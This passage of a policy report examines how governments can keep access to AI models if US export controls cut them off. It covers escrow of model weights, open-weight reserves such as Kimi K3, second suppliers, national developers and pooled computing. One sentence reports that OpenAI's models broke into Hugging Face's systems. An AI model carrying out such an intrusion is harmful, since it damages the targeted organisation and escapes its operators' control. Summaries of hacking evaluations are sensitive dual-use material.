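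No partner government has announced a guarantee from Washington that covers AI models. The Emirates accepted limits on its work with China and in return got mainly chips, which the US government still authorises in batches. Britain asked for an exemption only after it had lost access, and failed to get one. AI Frontiers argues that European leaders could have sought guaranteed early access before the crisis, when they would have been asking for a rule rather than a favour. The "trusted partners" scheme discussed at Évian might have provided such a guarantee, but it does not appear to exist yet.

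Even a short notice period would be valuable. The benefits ministry in the earlier example needed six months to replace its model, and the interruption cost it $18.54 million. With three months' notice, it would have had to work by hand for only three months. It would have saved $9 million on temporary staff and overtime and paid $1.5 million more for the old model, so the total cost would have fallen to about $11 million.

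Washington is unlikely to promise three months' notice for every user, because an attacker could use that time too. It might accept a narrower arrangement, such as Woodward and Rogoyski's proposal that developers build systems that can preserve access for allied cyber agencies, operators of essential services and teams that respond to cyberattacks while cutting off everyone else. A developer would have to verify these users in advance. Anthropic had no such system in June 2026.

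Governments also need something to offer. Song and colleagues recommend that neighbouring countries negotiate as a bloc, because a developer that could ignore one small market might not want to lose ten. AI Frontiers suggests that Europe offer computing power, which developers badly need. By May 2026 Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month to rent computing capacity from a competitor, Elon Musk's xAI. But hosting a data centre gives a government more influence over the developer than over Washington, which stopped Anthropic's foreign sales regardless of the cost to the company.

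### Exit terms and custody of the weights

A contract can make it easier for a government to leave a developer, even if it cannot guarantee that the service will continue. Song and colleagues recommend that governments require open interfaces, systems that work with more than one cloud provider, and the right to export data and models in widely used formats. Suppliers should also train government engineers to maintain the systems. These terms are easiest to get before the government signs, when several companies still want its business.

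The contract should also cover changes to the model, its price and its availability. A ministry could require a minimum notice period before the developer retires a version, time to test updates, and a limit on price rises. It could also require the developer to refund prepaid fees and help the ministry move to a replacement, even if a government order ends the service. Most customers who lost access to Fable 5 had no right to such refunds or help.

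Custody of the model's weights would protect a ministry much better. The developer could install a copy on machines the ministry controls, or place one in escrow with a third party that would release it under agreed conditions. Software buyers have long used escrow in case a supplier goes bankrupt. The US Defense Department had something close to the first arrangement, because it ran Claude on systems outside Anthropic's control.

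Foreign governments will find it much harder to get custody of model weights. OpenAI keeps the weights of its closed models in all its agreements, and an American export order could forbid the third party from releasing its copy. A developer might be more willing to hand over an older model, which earns less and reveals less about the developer's newest methods. An older model could be enough for a benefits office, but not for an agency that defends networks against new attacks.

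### Running models at home

A government can run inference at home by buying or renting chips in its own country and putting local staff in charge. With a licensed closed model, this protects against broken connections and makes foreign demands for data harder to enforce. With an open-weight model, it also lets the service continue after a foreign export order. Either way, the government still needs imported chips when the old ones wear out.

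Governments have been buying AI supercomputers for several years. Chavez (2024), in *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World*, reports that France spent about $44 million on an upgrade to its Jean Zay supercomputer that included 1,456 Nvidia H100 chips. Denmark's Gefion, with 1,528 of the same chips, cost about $100 million. The government paid 15 per cent, and a foundation linked to the drug company Novo Nordisk paid the rest.

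According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Britain has committed £2 billion to expanding public computing power twentyfold by 2030, and capacity grew about tenfold in the first year. Much of that capacity comes from Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that draws roughly 5 megawatts. One cluster for training frontier models draws 25 to 35 times as much power.

That comparison matters less than it seems if Britain mainly wants to run models. A supercomputer too small to train a frontier model may still run models that answer many questions from hospitals and tax offices. But researchers also want time on it, so the government has to decide in advance whose work would stop in an emergency.

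### Buying from several suppliers

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that a government use at least two independent suppliers and keep an open-weight model in reserve. A second supplier limits the damage if the first goes bankrupt, raises its prices or retires a model. It also lets the government credibly threaten to leave.

An example with invented probabilities shows what a second supplier can and cannot do. Suppose that each year, each developer has a 4 per cent chance of failing or withdrawing for its own reasons, and Washington has a 1 per cent chance of cutting off all American developers at once.

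| Suppliers | Yearly chance of losing all of them |
|---|---|
| One American | About 5 per cent |
| Two American | About 1.2 per cent |
| One American and one outside American control | About 0.2 per cent |

Adding a second American supplier removes about three-quarters of the risk, and nearly all the remaining risk comes from the US government. A second supplier would have been enough in June 2026, because the order covered only Anthropic, and OpenAI's models stayed online.

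Woodward and Rogoyski would prefer the two suppliers to come from different countries that produce frontier models. In practice, that means one from the United States and one from China, which few American allies would accept for sensitive work. A European or Canadian developer is more politically acceptable, but its best model may be weaker.

Most of the expense comes from keeping the second model ready. The benefits ministry's switch cost $3.54 million for engineers, tests, retraining and legal work. The ministry would have to pay most of this in advance, then repeat the tests whenever either model changed. Even the US government thinks such precautions are worthwhile. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a presidential memorandum of June 2026 that directs American national security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers and keep operational control of their systems.

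### Open-weight models as a reserve

An open-weight model is the only backup that no foreign government or developer can withdraw once a ministry has downloaded it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by Britain's AI Security Institute, notes that the original developer cannot change or retire a downloaded copy. A copy is also easy to store. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion weights, which would fit on an ordinary hard drive at one byte each.

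Running the model is much harder. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips, which would cost between $2 million and $4 million at the average cost per chip of the French and Danish supercomputers. Newer chips cost more. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep both the weights and enough computing power to use them. A ministry that planned to rent an open-weight model from an American cloud company could lose access to it in the same way as to a closed model.

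The benefits ministry can use these figures to decide whether a reserve is worth buying. Suppose the reserve lets each caseworker handle 55 applications a month, compared with 60 using the closed model and 40 by hand. During a six-month interruption, the ministry would need temporary staff for 5,000 applications a month instead of 20,000, saving $13.5 million. With a 5 per cent chance of an interruption each year, the reserve is worth about $675,000 a year.

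The chips alone would cost $400,000 to $800,000 a year if they lasted five years, so the ministry might lose money once it had paid for electricity and engineers. Sharing the machines with other ministries would help, but an American export order could affect all of them at once, so the reserve would need enough capacity for everyone. A better solution is to use the reserve every day. Song and colleagues recommend giving routine or sensitive tasks to local models and hard ones to frontier models. The machines would then be worth their cost, and staff would already know how to use them when the ministry lost access to the frontier model.

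When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fend off the attack, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

### What Kimi K3 could replace

The best evidence on the limits of a reserve is the joint assessment of Kimi K3 that the British and American AI institutes published that month (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The institutes tested whether the model could turn 41 known flaws in Google's Chrome browser into attacks, and whether it could break into a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a break-in that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

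| | GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in June | Kimi K3 | Most capable closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws it used to run its own code, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete break-ins, out of 10 attempts | 0 | 1 | 6 or 7 |

A cyber agency that lost access to its closed models in July 2026 could therefore have used Kimi K3 to look for weak points in a poorly defended network, but could not have relied on it to find out which browser flaws an expert attacker could exploit fully. Kimi K3 would probably have been good enough for much of the agency's other work, such as sorting alerts and checking code, but the institutes did not test this.

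Their tests also differ from a real attack. The simulated network had no defenders, did not penalise the model for setting off alarms, and contained a path the designers had deliberately left open. The institutes had disabled some of the American models' safeguards, but Kimi K3 attempted attacks with its own safeguards in place, which makes it as convenient for a criminal as for a defender who needs help quickly.

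Newer open-weight models are considerably better. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 after removing material on hacking from its training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on one hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, still far above its predecessor's 33 per cent. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (AsiaOne, 2026) links the decision to growing fears of AI-powered attacks. Removing the material also makes the model a slightly worse reserve for defenders, who need many of the same skills.

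Another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, can now complete browser attacks similar to those Kimi K3 could not. Researchers gave it security fixes for Firefox that the developers had published but not yet sent to users. It turned them into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The browser and the test differed from those in July, so the results are not directly comparable. But a government can no longer assume that only closed models can complete such attacks.

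The reserve has improved but has not clearly caught up. In July AISI found that the best open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. In October Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months, using different tests. A government that switched to its reserve would in effect be using closed models from about half a year earlier. It might save money. One attempt at the simulated network cost AISI about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2.

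### Depending on China instead

The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so critics argue that a reserve replaces one foreign dependence with another. They are right about future versions, because Beijing could stop its companies from publishing new models, and the existing copy would slowly become outdated. Developers can also change their licences. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights under a restrictive licence, according to the newsletter *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, so a ministry's lawyers should read the terms before an emergency.

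A downloaded model can also reflect its makers' politics. Chavez describes a model from Taiwan's national academy that gave 1 October, China's national day rather than Taiwan's, when someone asked about National Day. Training data from China probably contributed to the mistake. Taiwan's government has funded a separate $7.4 million model, TAIDE, partly to counter the influence of Chinese chatbots. TAIDE adapts Meta's open-weight Llama with local data.

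A Chinese open-weight model is less likely to be cut off suddenly than a closed American one, because China cannot switch off a copy that a ministry runs on its own computers. If the ministry also disconnects those computers from the internet, the model cannot send data to anyone. Existing tests cannot rule out a hidden fault in the model, however. A ministry that finds this risk unacceptable can use Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, and accept a somewhat longer lag behind the leading models.

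American policy could make Chinese models harder to use as well. In July 2026, Washington was reportedly considering restrictions on them. Woodward and Rogoyski report that a letter on behalf of 179 founders and companies asked for continued access, that Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta joined a statement arguing that defenders need open models, and that OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell closed models, lobbied on the other side. A government that had already saved a lawful copy of a model would be less affected by restrictions than one that relied on an American website or cloud service.

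### Mistral, Cohere and national champions

Unlike an open-weight file, a domestic developer can update the model, fix it and provide support. According to Chavez, the French and German governments supported funding rounds for France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha in 2023, and the Canadian government led a round for Canada's Cohere the following year.

These companies reduce the risk of an American order against a model, but they still need American technology. Song and colleagues report that Mistral's planned campus near Paris, with about 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, involves Nvidia and Abu Dhabi's MGX as well as a French state bank. The companies also have much less money than their competitors. Meta alone planned to invest $125 billion in 2026, more than Germany's defence budget, and AI Frontiers notes that Meta's models still trailed those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Woodward and Rogoyski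 cite an index in which the fifty highest-ranked foundation models all come from the United States or China.

Switching to a slightly weaker model can cost more than the loss it prevents. Suppose the benefits ministry switched permanently to a domestic model, and each caseworker then handled 55 applications a month instead of 60. The ministry would need 91 more caseworkers, costing about $4.4 million a year, while the switch would avoid an expected loss of less than $1 million. Unless the domestic model is much cheaper or does the job equally well, the ministry would do better to keep its developer as a second supplier.

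Foreign companies can also buy national champions. In 2026 the Canadian company Cohere acquired Aleph Alpha, Germany's best-known AI developer, and both presented the deal as a way to give governments an alternative to American companies. Meinhardt and colleagues see it as an example of a cross-border coalition. The deal may produce a stronger competitor, but German officials have given up some national control for a better chance that Aleph Alpha will survive.

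If a national developer succeeds and ministries have to buy from it, the country would have a domestic monopoly instead of a foreign one. The developer could raise its prices or neglect its product, and ministers who have praised it for years will find it hard to let it fail. South Korea has reduced this risk by choosing five teams to build national models and giving each public money, data and computing power. A government can also let its national developer compete with foreign companies for contracts, while requiring every supplier to use open interfaces.

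### Britain's Sovereign AI Fund

Britain launched its £500 million Sovereign AI Fund in April 2026. It works like a venture capital firm, usually buying between £1 million and £10 million of shares in a young company. It also offers faster visas, help with selling to the government, and the equivalent of up to 1 million hours of computing time on a single chip.

By July it had invested in four companies:

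- **Callosum** builds systems that combine different types of chips.
- **Ineffable Intelligence**, founded by the former DeepMind researcher David Silver, wants to build AI that learns for itself rather than by imitating people.
- **Isomorphic Labs** uses AI to discover drugs.
- **CuspAI** designs new materials, for example for chips and batteries.

None of these companies offers a ministry a replacement for ChatGPT or Claude today, and only Ineffable might eventually compete with the leading developers of general models. Isomorphic began as part of Google's parent company, so investing in it does little to reduce Britain's reliance on Google. These could still be good investments, and a British company that supplied an essential chip material might one day give the country some bargaining power.

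The fund is also small for its stated purpose. Anthropic raised almost a hundred times as much in a single round in May. A million hours of computing time is enough to run 114 chips for a year, but a frontier cluster of 100,000 chips would use it up in ten hours. Some British investors have called the fund "a drop in the ocean" and say that expensive electricity and slow grid connections are bigger obstacles.

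The government has since begun to act as a customer too. In September it started a scheme to buy research and development from British AI companies, and its next budget added £140 million for this and for investments in robotics. A first government contract can help a small company more than another investment, because it provides revenue and evidence that the product works. It is too early to tell whether these companies will grow in Britain or sell themselves to American buyers.

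### Sharing capacity between countries

Countries can share costs that none of them can afford alone. The European Union already pools money for supercomputers through a joint body, EuroHPC, and it plans four or five AI "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of this size costs $3 billion to $5 billion. Five would therefore cost up to $25 billion and have about 500,000 chips in total, slightly fewer than Musk's Colossus 2 already has. AI Frontiers reports that the EU has scaled down its plans and repeatedly delayed a related law on cloud computing and AI.

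Smaller projects have produced results sooner. Singapore spent about $52 million on SEA-LION, a family of models for 11 South-East Asian languages. Chavez reports that the first version was much worse than GPT-4 overall but better at recognising the emotional tone of text in the region's languages. Singapore trained that version from scratch, then built the next two on open-weight models from Meta and Google. It still did the regional-language work that foreign developers had neglected, but no longer paid to duplicate the rest.

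The partners do not have to be neighbours. In 2026 India gained a supercomputer with Emirati money and American chips. AI Frontiers suggests a more ambitious model, the Eurofighter Typhoon combat aircraft, which Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain developed together. But partners in such projects can block each other's plans. For several years Germany held up a Eurofighter sale to Saudi Arabia that Britain wanted.

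The members of a shared AI project would have to agree on who gets computing power when all of them need it. If Washington cut off European governments all at once, each would want to move its hospitals and ministries to the shared machines. A written rule reserving a fixed share for each country would be less efficient in normal times, but the members would not have to negotiate during the emergency.

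### Galileo and the cost of duplication

Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, is the best-known case of allies duplicating an American technology they could already use. The United States provided GPS for free, but Europe wanted a system that Washington could not cut off in a crisis. Galileo began service in December 2016, after about seventeen years of work and more than €10 billion in spending.

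A second satellite system also protects against ordinary failures, although an economist could call much of it waste because most drivers would have reached their destinations with GPS alone. When a fault took Galileo offline for almost a week in July 2019, phones kept using GPS. Modern receivers use both systems, so phones could also rely on Galileo if GPS failed. An AI reserve needs a similar design, with software that can send the same request to either model.

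Sharing a system with allies still leaves some political risk. Britain helped pay for Galileo but lost access to its encrypted service for governments after leaving the EU.

The comparison with Galileo is much less encouraging on cost. A navigation satellite can work for more than a decade, while a frontier model falls behind within months. If Europe trained one frontier model a year, starting at $1 billion, and the price doubled annually (the low end of current estimates), five models would cost $31 billion. That is about three times as much as Galileo in less than a third of the time. Galileo is therefore a good argument for having an alternative, but not for trying to match the leading developers every year.

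Woodward and Rogoyski argue that controls on AI models can do a lot of harm before they fail. If a country lost the best defensive models for two years, getting them back in the third would not make up for the loss. Some people doubt that governments need an alternative at all, because controls on software rarely last. Woodward and Rogoyski accept the comparison with the 1990s, when the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, but researchers published the methods, programmers shared the code, and Washington had largely dropped the rules by 2000.

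### Staff, security and practice

Unglamorous measures, such as basic computer security and skilled staff, may deserve funding first. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that independent testing and a supply of trained staff would cost tens of millions of dollars a year. Without such testing and staff, a government cannot tell whether its reserve is good enough, whether an update has made its main model worse, or whether a "sovereign" product is worth the price.

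Staff then need to practise switching to the reserve model. A ministry could switch off its main model for a day, move the work to the reserve and count how many applications the reserve processes. It might discover that the reserve cannot read an old file format, or that the only engineer who knows the system is on holiday. If it runs the exercise twice a year, it can fix such problems while the main model is still available.
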